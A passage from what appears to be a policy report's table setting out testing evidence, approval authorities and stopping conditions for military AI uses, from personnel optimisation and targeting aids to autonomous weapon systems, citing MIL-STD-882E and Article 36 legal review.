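| Optimisation function: personnel | **Recommendation:** results for each group, a sample of rejected files, and comparison with a simpler model | **Recommendation:** a senior personnel official, after legal advice | **Law:** unlawful discrimination, or use of material a promotion board may not consider. **Recommendation:** no way for candidates to object |
| Optimisation function: sensors and maintenance | **Policy:** the safety work MIL-STD-882E requires for the possible mishap. **Recommendation:** error rates for each expected condition | **Recommendation:** the official responsible for the system that receives the output | **Recommendation:** an output that can reach a weapon or cancel an inspection without assessment of that use |
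| Decision aid: targeting | **Recommendation:** the catch rate for planted errors at wartime speed, and the share of correct outputs that users reject | **Law, but disputed:** legal review by states bound by Article 36. **Recommendation:** a senior commander outside the unit that will use it | **Recommendation:** too little time for a proper check, no separate source, or a catch rate below the agreed minimum |
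| Decision aid: other uses | **Recommendation:** trials with ordinary users in difficult conditions | **Recommendation:** the command responsible for those users | **Recommendation:** users who misunderstand what the aid checks, or can't safely reject its advice |
| Autonomous function: unarmed | **Recommendation:** trials with lost links, accidental commands and people or vehicles nearby | **Recommendation:** a safety official independent of the developer | **Recommendation:** no way for people in danger to stop the machine |
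| Autonomous weapon system | **Policy:** realistic tests against an adapting enemy, and new tests after changes. **Recommendation:** trials in which holding fire is correct, including some with the link cut | **Law:** legal review by states bound by Article 36. **Policy:** legal review and two senior approvals in the United States, unless the senior review is exempt or waived | **Law:** a finding that international law prohibits its use. **Policy:** refusal of a required approval. **Recommendation:** more mistaken attacks than the limit set before testing |
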